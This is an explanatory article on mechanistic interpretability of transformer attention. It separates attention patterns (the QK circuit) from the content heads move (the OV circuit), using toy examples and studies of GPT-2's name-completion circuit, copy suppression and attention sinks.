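# Attention patterns and value content in transformers: what each carries

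## How an attention head separates where it reads from what it moves

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The central operation of a transformer is attention, which lets the computation at one position in the text use information from other positions. Each attention layer does this with several small units, called attention heads, that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study in detail, has 144 attention heads.

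An attention head sets how much each position takes from itself and earlier positions, as well as what information moves and what effect it has where it arrives. The amounts, called attention weights, form a table called the attention pattern (or attention map), with one row for each reading position. Each row sums to 1. A head's contribution to the computation depends on both the weights and the content. Even when a weight is large, the content can be close to zero or push the prediction the opposite way from what the weight suggests. People have often treated attention patterns as explanations of what a model did, in large part because the patterns are easy to plot as heat maps. Only experiments can settle whether the weights or the content produce a given behaviour, and those experiments rely on the arithmetic of a single head.

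### From text to attention pattern

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The model's layers then update the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its output to the vector. The stream itself does no computation. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next token.

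Every head has four learned projection matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, for query, key, value and output. The head uses W_Q and W_K to compute its attention pattern. If X is the matrix of residual-stream vectors, with one row per position, then multiplying X by W_Q gives each position a query vector, and multiplying X by W_K gives each position a key vector. Queries and keys are much shorter than the residual-stream vectors. GPT-2 small divides its 768 dimensions among the 12 heads of a layer, so each query and each key has 64 entries (*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, 2026).

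The head then scores every pair of positions by the dot product of the reader's query and the source's key: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the two vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, because a model that learns to predict the next token must not see it. Last comes the softmax function, which exponentiates each score in a row and divides by the row's total. Leaving out the mask, the whole procedure is

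A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), with Q = XW_Q and K = XW_K.

Suppose one reading position has three sources with scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 7, 2 and 1, so the attention weights are roughly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

### What the head moves

Multiplying X by W_V gives each position a value vector, in GPT-2 small again with 64 entries. For each reading position the head adds up the value vectors of the sources, each multiplied by its attention weight. W_O then maps the sum back to 768 numbers, which go into the residual stream:

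output = A X W_V W_O.

The order of the factors in A X W_V W_O shows the separation. A multiplies X from the left and mixes its rows, which are positions. W_V W_O multiplies from the right and transforms every row in the same way, whatever its position. The two operations give the same result in either order. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of source tokens "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes it. Their names for the two parts are still used. The QK circuit, set by W_Q and W_K, determines the attention pattern, and the OV circuit, set by W_V and W_O, determines what the head writes when it reads a given position.

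A source position's contribution to the output is its attention weight times its value vector times W_O. The head's output is the sum of these contributions, and the layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Because both are sums, a researcher can isolate the contribution of one head, or of one source position within a head.

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, then multiplied out each head's QK and OV circuits into tables over the vocabulary. The QK table gives the score between any reading token and any source token. The OV table gives the change in every possible next token's logit when the head attends to a given source. Judging by the eigenvalues of the OV tables, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attention to a token raised the logit of that same token. Because neither table includes the reading, source and next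 tokens together, heads make a characteristic error. If one head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because its OV circuit adds the same thing for "keep" whichever token attends to it. Such errors were very common in the models they examined.

### A worked example

In a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream, for example, a head reads at the last word of "The red car". The projected value of a source is its value vector multiplied by W_O.

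| Source | Attention weight | Projected value | Contribution | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| red | 0.2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| car | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.10, 0) | 0.10 |

The output is (0.17, 0.40). A heat map of this head would show a dark cell at "The" and pale ones elsewhere, although "The" adds the least to the output of the three tokens and "red" adds several times as much as either neighbour. This also happens in trained models, where a position, often the first token, can receive a large share of attention regardless of its meaning while its value vector stays small. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

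Multiplying W_O by −1 leaves the pattern at exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, because neither the queries nor the keys involve W_O, but it changes the output to (−0.17, −0.40). The head now directly lowers every logit it used to raise, by the same amount. Two heads can therefore have identical heat maps and opposite effects. The pattern can also change while the content stays fixed: with the original W_O, swapping the weights of "The" and "red" changes the output to (0.12, 1.40). Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different patterns can also give the same output when the text is longer than the head's dimension.

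### Why the single matrices have no fixed meaning

Studying W_Q or W_V on its own can be misleading, particularly when comparing two versions of a model, because different matrices can produce the same head. W_Q and W_K affect the scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K leaves the scores unchanged. More generally, for any invertible d × d matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ gives W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, which equals the original product. Similarly, replacing W_V with W_V R and W_O with R⁻¹W_O, for any invertible R, leaves the product W_V W_O unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the two products, rather than the four matrices, as the canonical description of a head.

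The length of a query vector, or the angle between two keys, can change while the model computes the same function. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that such quantities are properties of one way of writing the model down rather than of the model itself.

Rescaling heads in this way can change which ones a pruning method deletes. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled the heads of trained models, checked that the predictions had not changed, and then pruned heads by a ranking of their gradients. A gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as a weight changes, and pruning methods often treat a large one as a sign of importance. In one of 14 tests, on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the rankings before and after rescaling disagreed on four of the 22 heads to delete.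 The two models had behaved identically before pruning, but afterwards one kept an accuracy of 94.84% while the other fell to 50.92%, about the level of guessing.

Newer architectures reduce this freedom but do not remove it. Many models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key through angles that depend on its position in the text. The score for two positions at distance Δ then depends on the product of the query and key matrices with a rotation R(Δ) between them. As Bento (2026) works out in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, a family of products, one per distance, therefore has a fixed meaning. Far fewer matrices M leave the entire family unchanged, though plain rescaling still does. Kim notes that in grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values, the rescaling must apply to the group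 together. The position method does not affect the content side.

Even the product W_Q W_Kᵀ contains slightly more information than the attention pattern, because the softmax removes anything that adds the same amount to every score in a row. A change in W_Q during further training therefore doesn't show that the pattern has changed. To find out, a researcher has to multiply W_Q by W_Kᵀ and run some text through the model.

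### Where the separation gives out

Everything so far is exact for one head whose pattern stays fixed. In a model with several layers, each head adds its output to the residual stream, and heads in later layers compute their own queries, keys and values from that stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. It has three forms, depending on whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, keys or values.

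When a later head reads an earlier head's output through its value vectors (V-composition), the attention pattern and the content moved remain separate. The two heads' combined effect has its own pattern, the product A₂A₁ of their patterns, and its own content matrix, the product of their OV circuits. Together they act like a single "virtual" head that moves information from one position to a second and then to a third.

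Composition through queries or keys differs in that the content one head moves helps determine another head's attention pattern. The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Mira Okafor" and later repeats "Mira", and that each name is one token.

1. A head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the token just before. At "Okafor" it writes into the stream the information that the preceding token was "Mira".
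2. A head in the second layer computes its keys from that stream. The key at "Okafor" now reflects "preceded by Mira".
3. At the second "Mira", the query of this later head matches that key, and the head attends to "Okafor".
4. Its OV circuit copies, so the logit of "Okafor" goes up.

The second head's attention pattern correctly shows which token it copied, but the reason for the pattern is in the earlier head's OV circuit. Negating the earlier head's W_O would leave that head's own heat map unchanged but remove the match at "Okafor" that the later head depends on. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary language statistics could not help. A bug had distorted their diagram of which heads feed into which, but the corrected version kept this link and showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last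 several tokens.

Some of this can be read from the weights alone. Bento splits the QK product into a term that ignores distance and a term that varies with it, and measures the second relative to the first. Induction heads match content regardless of its position, so they should score low. In four rotary models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads all fell in the bottom 7 to 30% of heads. The score measures what a head can do with position, and many low-scoring heads are not induction heads.

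Composition also makes the labels on a heat map less reliable. Each label names the token that entered at that position, but the head reads whatever the position holds by that layer. The two start to differ early in the model. When the vocabulary has no entry for a word, the model receives the word as several tokens, and the last one gathers information from the others. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the last token's attention to the earlier ones is high in the first two or three layers and then drops steeply.

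Brunner and colleagues measured mixing in BERT, a 2018 Google model whose positions can read in both directions, by testing how sensitive the vector at each position was to each input token. The position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. A learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search could still identify that token 93% of the time in the last layer. The amount of mixing found depends a good deal on the measure and the model. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applies another measure to the part of a translation model that processes the source sentence, and puts the own-token share in the last layer at 41%, which still leaves more than half to other tokens.

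Training probably links the two circuits even where the algebra leaves them free. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues approximated attention layers of an 18-layer model with 100,000 learned features, each meant to stand for one recognisable kind of information. Each feature learned both what to carry and which blend of the heads' patterns to carry it along. For comparison, the researchers took features that a separate method had learned without regard to attention and moved those through the heads. These were harder to interpret and, over most of the range tested, reproduced the layer no better or clearly worse. The researchers infer that where information moves and what moves are probably coupled in trained models, but they describe the work as preliminary. They also found that confining each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active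 features for the same accuracy, so one head may well be the wrong unit for some jobs.

### Four ways to intervene

The algebra cannot determine which part of a head matters for a given behaviour, so researchers measure it. Nearly all the measurements are versions of four operations.

The logit contribution of a head is how much its output directly raises or lowers the model's score for a given next token. It is the dot product of the head's output and that token's unembedding vector. If the vector for "stopped" in the toy model were (0, 1), the head reading "The red car" would add 0.40 to the logit of "stopped", all of it from "red". The measure leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

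Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average to see what depends on it. The measured effect includes indirect effects, such as changed attention patterns in later heads. The choice of replacement matters because a zero vector may be unlike anything later layers received in training, and the damage may then come more from the unusual input than from the loss of the component. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, addresses this by giving early positions an average state that keeps what the token itself supplies and drops anything specific to the other tokens in the input. Cruder methods, such as letting each token attend only to itself, failed to preserve performance when applied across many layers.

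Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run, or from another model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, gave three language models of 6 to 7 billion parameters questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at one layer, overwrote the vectors at "Italy" with those for "France" from a different prompt. In the lower and middle layers, this changed the answer to "Paris". In roughly the top third of the layers, the answer remained "Rome" because the information about the country had already moved to the position that produces the answer. A heavy attention weight on "Italy" in those upper layers would be poor evidence that the model was still using the country's name. The turning point varies with the task. In a similar test on one-digit sums, overwriting the earlier positions with noise hurt performance until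 the last tenth of the layers.

Freezing a pattern means recording a head's attention weights in one run and forcing the head to use them in another, regardless of its new queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues point out that freezing all the patterns in a model made only of attention layers makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. It also prevents content from changing any pattern. If a researcher changes W_V in one head and freezes all the patterns, any remaining effect comes from the change in content. Without the freeze, some of the effect may come from later heads attending elsewhere. The reverse experiment replaces a head's pattern with one from another source and leaves its values alone, like the swap that changed the toy head's output from (0.17, 0.40) to (0.12, 1.40). Both experiments share a weakness with zero ablation, because the forced combination of pattern and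 content may be one the model would never produce by itself.

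## Name completion in GPT-2: heads with the same attention and opposite effects

Heads with similar heat maps and opposite effects occur in trained models as well as toy ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found them while studying how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The task requires no knowledge of the world, because the answer is whichever of the two names has occurred only once.

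Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The researchers attributed most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144 heads. They label each head by layer and then head number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

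| Class | Heads | Reads at → attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John" → first "John" | lets induction heads find that word |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | marks the name as a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → word after first "John" | marks the name as a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word → second "John" | lowers name movers' attention to "John" |
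| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word → "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word → "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last word → various names | compensates if the name movers are missing |

### From the repeated name to the answer

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt and replaced one head's output with its output on a matching prompt that contained three unrelated names. They applied the replacement along only one route, such as directly to the logits or into the queries of certain later heads. If the logit difference fell a lot, that route mattered. They traced the circuit backwards from the logits, but it is easier to follow in the order the model computes it.

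The first steps happen at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and some information about where. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the last word of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. From there, they attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Path patching showed that the earlier heads affect them mainly through their values.

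The output of the S-inhibition heads enters the queries of the name movers and reduces their attention to "John". Patching all four S-inhibition heads along this route made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In the unmodified model, they attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy that name into the output.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the two positions swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". With both signals reversed, it fell to −3.16, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied that name instead. Their OV circuits will copy either name.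 The attention pattern determines which one, and that pattern depends on what earlier heads wrote.

### Name movers and negative name movers

Path patching from each head directly to the logits found five heads with a large direct effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally favor the correct answer. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two normally oppose the correct answer, even though they also attend to "Mary".

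Wang and colleagues tested the OV circuits with a copying score. They multiplied the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. The score is the share of 1,000 cases in which the same name was among the five highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, the researchers flipped the sign of the OV matrix first, and the score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. The negative heads therefore pick out the name as precisely as the name movers do, but lower its logit instead of raising it.

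The test is a simplification, since a head in layer 9 or above receives a vector that many more layers have changed. But the result held up on real prompts. The more attention a name mover put on a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. A negative head writes more in the opposite direction as its attention to a name increases. In these heads, attention weight is therefore a good guide to the size of the effect on a name, but the sign of the effect depends entirely on the OV circuit.

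### What the negative heads do

It is odd for training to produce a head that lowers the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7 (written there as L10H7) on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. On that data, the head is useful on average. *All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing) gives an example in which the model, without head 10.7, completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war".

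This mechanism is called copy suppression. Earlier parts of the model raise the logit of a token that already appears in the text, such as "love". Head 10.7 computes its query from the residual stream, which contains that prediction. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there, and its OV circuit then lowers the logit of "love".

In the name task, earlier layers predict "Mary" because two of the name movers are in layer 9. McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding output for unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", with a remaining gap of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. So the two kinds of head attend to "Mary" for different reasons, which a heat map doesn't show. The name movers attend to it because other heads have steered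 them away from "John", and the negative heads do so because the name movers have already predicted "Mary".

The researchers checked each half of head 10.7 against the whole vocabulary. For the OV half, they calculated how the logits would change if the head attended to a single token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, the attended token was among those ten in 78.24% of cases where the attention weight was above 10%.

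To test the QK side, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to stand for a model that is predicting that token, and scored it against every possible source token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself scored highest. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that only matched identical tokens might have passed this test too. As a control, they used input-side vectors as queries and found a weaker match, which suggests that the head does respond to predictions.

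### How much of head 10.7 copy suppression explains

The headline result is that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's behaviour. To get this figure, McDougall and colleagues first replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average. They measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Then they put the head back but kept only what copy suppression requires, and measured again. The share explained is

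1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's effect averaged out).

The removal used two filters. The content filter kept only the part of each source token's contribution that lowers that same token's logit. The source filter kept contributions only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with averages. The content filter alone preserved 81.1% of the effect, the source filter alone preserved 95.2%, and both together preserved 76.9%.

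The source filter keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it retains, so the 76.9% is evidence only that the head acts mostly on tokens the model is already predicting, not that those predictions explain the attention pattern. In a harder test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention scores using only the part of the residual stream that lies along each source token's unembedding vector, and left the OV circuit unchanged. This recovered 25% of the effect. Grouping related word forms and fitting two extra numbers per token raised that to 61%. Some other component of the query clearly matters, but the researchers do not know what it represents.

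The 76.9% figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression recovers 82% of the head's average effect on the model's loss (its prediction error), but only 45% of the absolute change in loss measured token by token. The filters also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so 76.9% is less striking than it would be against a baseline of zero, though head 10.7 did score highest. There is a solid account of what the head writes, but only a partial one of why it attends where it does.

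Copy suppression explains why removing both negative heads has a much larger effect than removing either one. In Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit, with every head outside it averaged out, the logit difference is about 3.1. It is 3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7, and 4.07 without both. Once one negative head has lowered "Mary", less of that prediction is left for the other to suppress, so when one is removed, the other partly compensates by suppressing more.

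Copy suppression can look like a more specific mechanism when the test is narrow. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues studied heads that promote factual answers when the prompt contains a false statement. These heads suppress copying in general, and strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues did not work out what the position signal contains, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding text at the start of the prompt made almost no difference (3.57 against 3.56). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

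A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector it receives from only a few of them. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small. Its input was the attention-weighted sums of value vectors from all 12 heads, concatenated, before multiplication by W_O. Each head has its own section of the concatenated vector, so every feature can be split into one piece per head to see which heads write it. With the attention patterns held fixed, a feature's activation can also be split into contributions from each source position.

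The researchers deleted features one at a time from the output of layer 5, which contains induction heads. Three of the deletions noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three features were active on repeated names, but they differed in whether the name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

Kissane and colleagues then tested this idea without the dictionaries. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a prompt that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting the outputs to zero. Using outputs from a prompt that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The result fits with the induction heads attending to the word after the first "John", which is "and"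 only when John comes first in the pair.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also used dictionaries on this task. Its results closely matched the circuit of heads but showed subtle differences between the two name orders, which earlier work had treated as one case. They therefore support the earlier map of which heads feed which others, but revise the account of the content those heads pass on. These dictionaries do not explain the QK circuits. Franco and Crovella (2024) studied those circuits in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* by splitting each head's QK matrix into simpler components and tracing which earlier heads write into them.

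Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads and judged that about 90% of the heads do at least two unrelated jobs. "Name mover" therefore describes what a head does on these prompts, and the same head may do something else on other text.

### Smaller circuits and the eigenvalue reading

GPT-2 small learned this task while learning to predict text in general. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on this task alone. Each input has two names, then one of them again, then a marker where the model must give the other name. With six names there are only 60 sequences, and every training batch contained them all, so the results don't show how the models would handle unseen names. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability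 of about 0.5. With two heads and the same total number of parameters, the model was always right.

According to Adhikari, the first head adds the two names together, and the second mostly adds the correct name minus the incorrect one. Summing the two heads' outputs leaves the correct name and roughly cancels the incorrect one.

Adhikari supports this with an eigenvalue analysis. An eigenvector of a head's OV table is a mixture of tokens that the table returns as a multiple of itself, and the multiple is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture, which is copying. A negative one means suppression, and complex eigenvalues mean that the table also rotates the mixture into others. One number summarises the balance:

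(sum of the eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values).

This score is 1 for a head whose eigenvalues are all positive and −1 for one whose eigenvalues are all negative. Multiplying W_O by −1 reverses the score's sign. In Adhikari's model, the first head's OV table mainly copies. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts, which fits a head that adds one name and subtracts another.

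For the QK tables, the balance is −0.06 in the first head and −0.65 in the second, and Adhikari reads the second as strongly inhibitory. This reading is less convincing because the eigenvalues reflect the whole table, including scores between names that never affect the answer. In a one-layer model, the answer depends only on the row containing the final marker's scores for each token. The eigenvalues also leave out position, which matters a great deal here, since a model trained without position information was right only about 70% of the time.

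The heat maps have a similar problem. On average, the second head seems to pick out the unrepeated name among the first two. But in a one-layer model, each source's score depends only on its own token and position, so the ratio between the weights on the first two names must be the same for "John Mary John" as for "John Mary Mary". These prompts differ only in the third position, so the information about which name is repeated has to come from that position's score and value vector.

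Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. Queries and values are also the main routes in GPT-2 small, where information about the repeated name reaches the S-inhibition heads through their values and the name movers through their queries.

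### Backup heads, templates and other models

Ablation alone would have understated the name movers' contribution. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They singled out eight of these as backup name movers. The effect of head 10.7 also changed sign and began to favour the correct name.

McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this repair to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once nothing has predicted "Mary". The name movers' output normally reduces the backup heads' attention to "Mary", so without it the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy the name. In both cases, removing one head's content changes another head's attention pattern. It is unclear why backup heads respond this way, since removing the part of the signal that directly predicts "Mary" made little difference to most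 of them.

The 26 heads also don't fully explain how the model completes names. By themselves they reach 87% of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the isolated circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart.

The templates are another limit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that the proposed algorithm assumes only the subject's name is repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. This confirms that the model relies on detecting repeats. But it still preferred the right name in about three quarters of cases, which an algorithm that removed every repeated name could not do, because it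 would have no names left to choose from.

Success rates also vary with the scoring method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compared only the two names' scores and counted 463 errors in 42,584 prompts, about 1%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy, presumably lower because the correct name had to score higher than every other token.

Most of this evidence comes from one small, old model. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads with a direct effect on the answer attend to neither name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and found only one active negative head, 19.1, which helps the model answer correctly by making the repeated name less likely.

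*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes helpful heads of this kind in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and reports that the suppression develops later in training. The heads attend to the second mention of the repeated name with average weights of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527, respectively, and their direct effects on that name's logit are −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27. The largest model's head has the strongest effect with little more than half the attention weight of the smallest model's, although logits in different models are not strictly comparable.

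## Tokens that receive much attention and contribute little

When GPT-2 small completes a name, a head's attention weight on the name indicates the size of the head's effect well, but not its sign. For attention sinks, the weight doesn't reliably indicate even the size. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average but accounts for 14% of what the attention layers write (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026, *Contribution Weights*).

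In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that a position's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by the norm (the length) of its value vector. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks at the first few tokens of a language model's input. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) summarises later work that found sinks in many models and on many kinds of input. Sinks emerge during pretraining, and the optimiser, the training data, the loss function and the way a model normalises its attention weights affect them.

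### Why the softmax produces sinks

The softmax makes every row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to distribute its full weight even if its query matches no key well. Spreading that weight over ordinary tokens would write an average of their content into the residual stream, whether or not it was useful. Putting the weight on a position with a tiny value vector avoids this.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how small the vector must be. Suppose the sink takes at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. Then the sink's value vector v satisfies

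‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

For example, if a sink takes 95% of the attention, V is 1 and δ is 0.05, the other positions' combined contribution has a length of at most 0.05. The sink's contribution can then be at most 0.10 long, and its value vector at most about 0.11 long.

A head could also produce no output by attending to several values that cancel. Fesser and colleagues tested which solution training produces, using a single head and random input vectors. The head had to output zero if the input pointed towards a fixed direction and reproduce the input otherwise, so a permanently inactive head would fail. In every run, training produced a sink with a value vector close to zero.

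Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, traced how the projection weights do this in trained language models. Early MLP layers give the sink token a few enormous entries, often thousands of times the usual size. Normalisation then rescales the vector before each attention layer. Those entries dominate the result, so the sink enters attention as nearly the same vector regardless of the text.

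The sink token's vector starts out roughly at right angles to the vectors of ordinary tokens. W_K turns it away from them, so the cosine similarity between the sink's key and ordinary keys is about −0.55 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). W_Q gives ordinary tokens queries that point towards the sink's key, with a cosine of about 0.50, compared with −0.20 between ordinary queries and keys. W_V shrinks the sink's vector almost to zero. The QK circuit therefore makes ordinary tokens likely to attend to the sink, but the OV circuit adds very little to their output when they do.

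*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) reviews several accounts of why a model benefits from this. Barbero and colleagues hold that sinks stop heads from mixing too much information across positions. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an explicit gate on attention, found that the sinks disappeared, and concluded that a sink is an implicit gate. These accounts are compatible, since a head that can switch itself off also mixes less.

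### Measuring contribution instead of attention

The simplest correction multiplies the attention weight by the norm of the projected value (the value vector times W_O). This gives the length of a source's contribution, but not its direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights include direction as well. If a source has attention weight α and projected value u, and the output is o, its contribution weight is

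c = α × (‖u‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, u).

A source's contribution weight is the signed share of the output that comes from that source. It is positive if the source reinforces the output, negative if it opposes it, and zero if the two are at right angles. The contribution weights of all sources add up to 1. When o is the output of a whole attention layer, the sum also includes all its heads. In the toy head applied to "The red car", "The" has an attention weight of 0.7 but a contribution weight of only 0.06, while "red" has a contribution weight of 0.85.

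A researcher can also intervene by zeroing the value vector at one position, keeping that layer's attention weights, and running the rest of the model. The result includes effects on later layers, which neither formula covers.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the formulas in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each formula, set the projected values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Contribution weights best separated tokens that mattered from tokens that did not. Raw attention did worst, and norm-based measures came in between.

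Direction explains much of the difference between attention weights and contribution weights. For tokens after the first in LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying them by the relative norm raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights alone explained 8%, and the product of norm and cosine explained 73%.

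A norm-based measure can be badly wrong when contributions cancel. If two sources contribute (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0), their norms are 1 and 0.9, but the output is only (0.1, 0). Contribution weights reflect the cancellation, but their values are 10 and −9, which are hard to read as shares. This matters for sinks because a head doing nothing has an output close to zero. Dividing by the whole layer's output, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone do in their main tests, makes such extreme values less likely.

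Including direction can increase a sink's apparent importance. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the first token's average weight is 0.632 by attention, 0.147 by the norm-based measure and 0.243 by contribution weight. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model are 0.708, 0.159 and 0.142. The paper lists the same three figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

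### Small value vectors still have an effect

Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sink tokens from removal in their main comparison of formulas. When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They treat this as a failure of attention as a measure of meaning, which is reasonable if the question is which words matter. But the collapse also shows that the models depend on tokens that the corrected measures rank low. The opposite test, which removes low-ranked tokens, had a similar problem in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most measures ranked some of these sinks as unimportant, so removing them early hurt the model's predictions.

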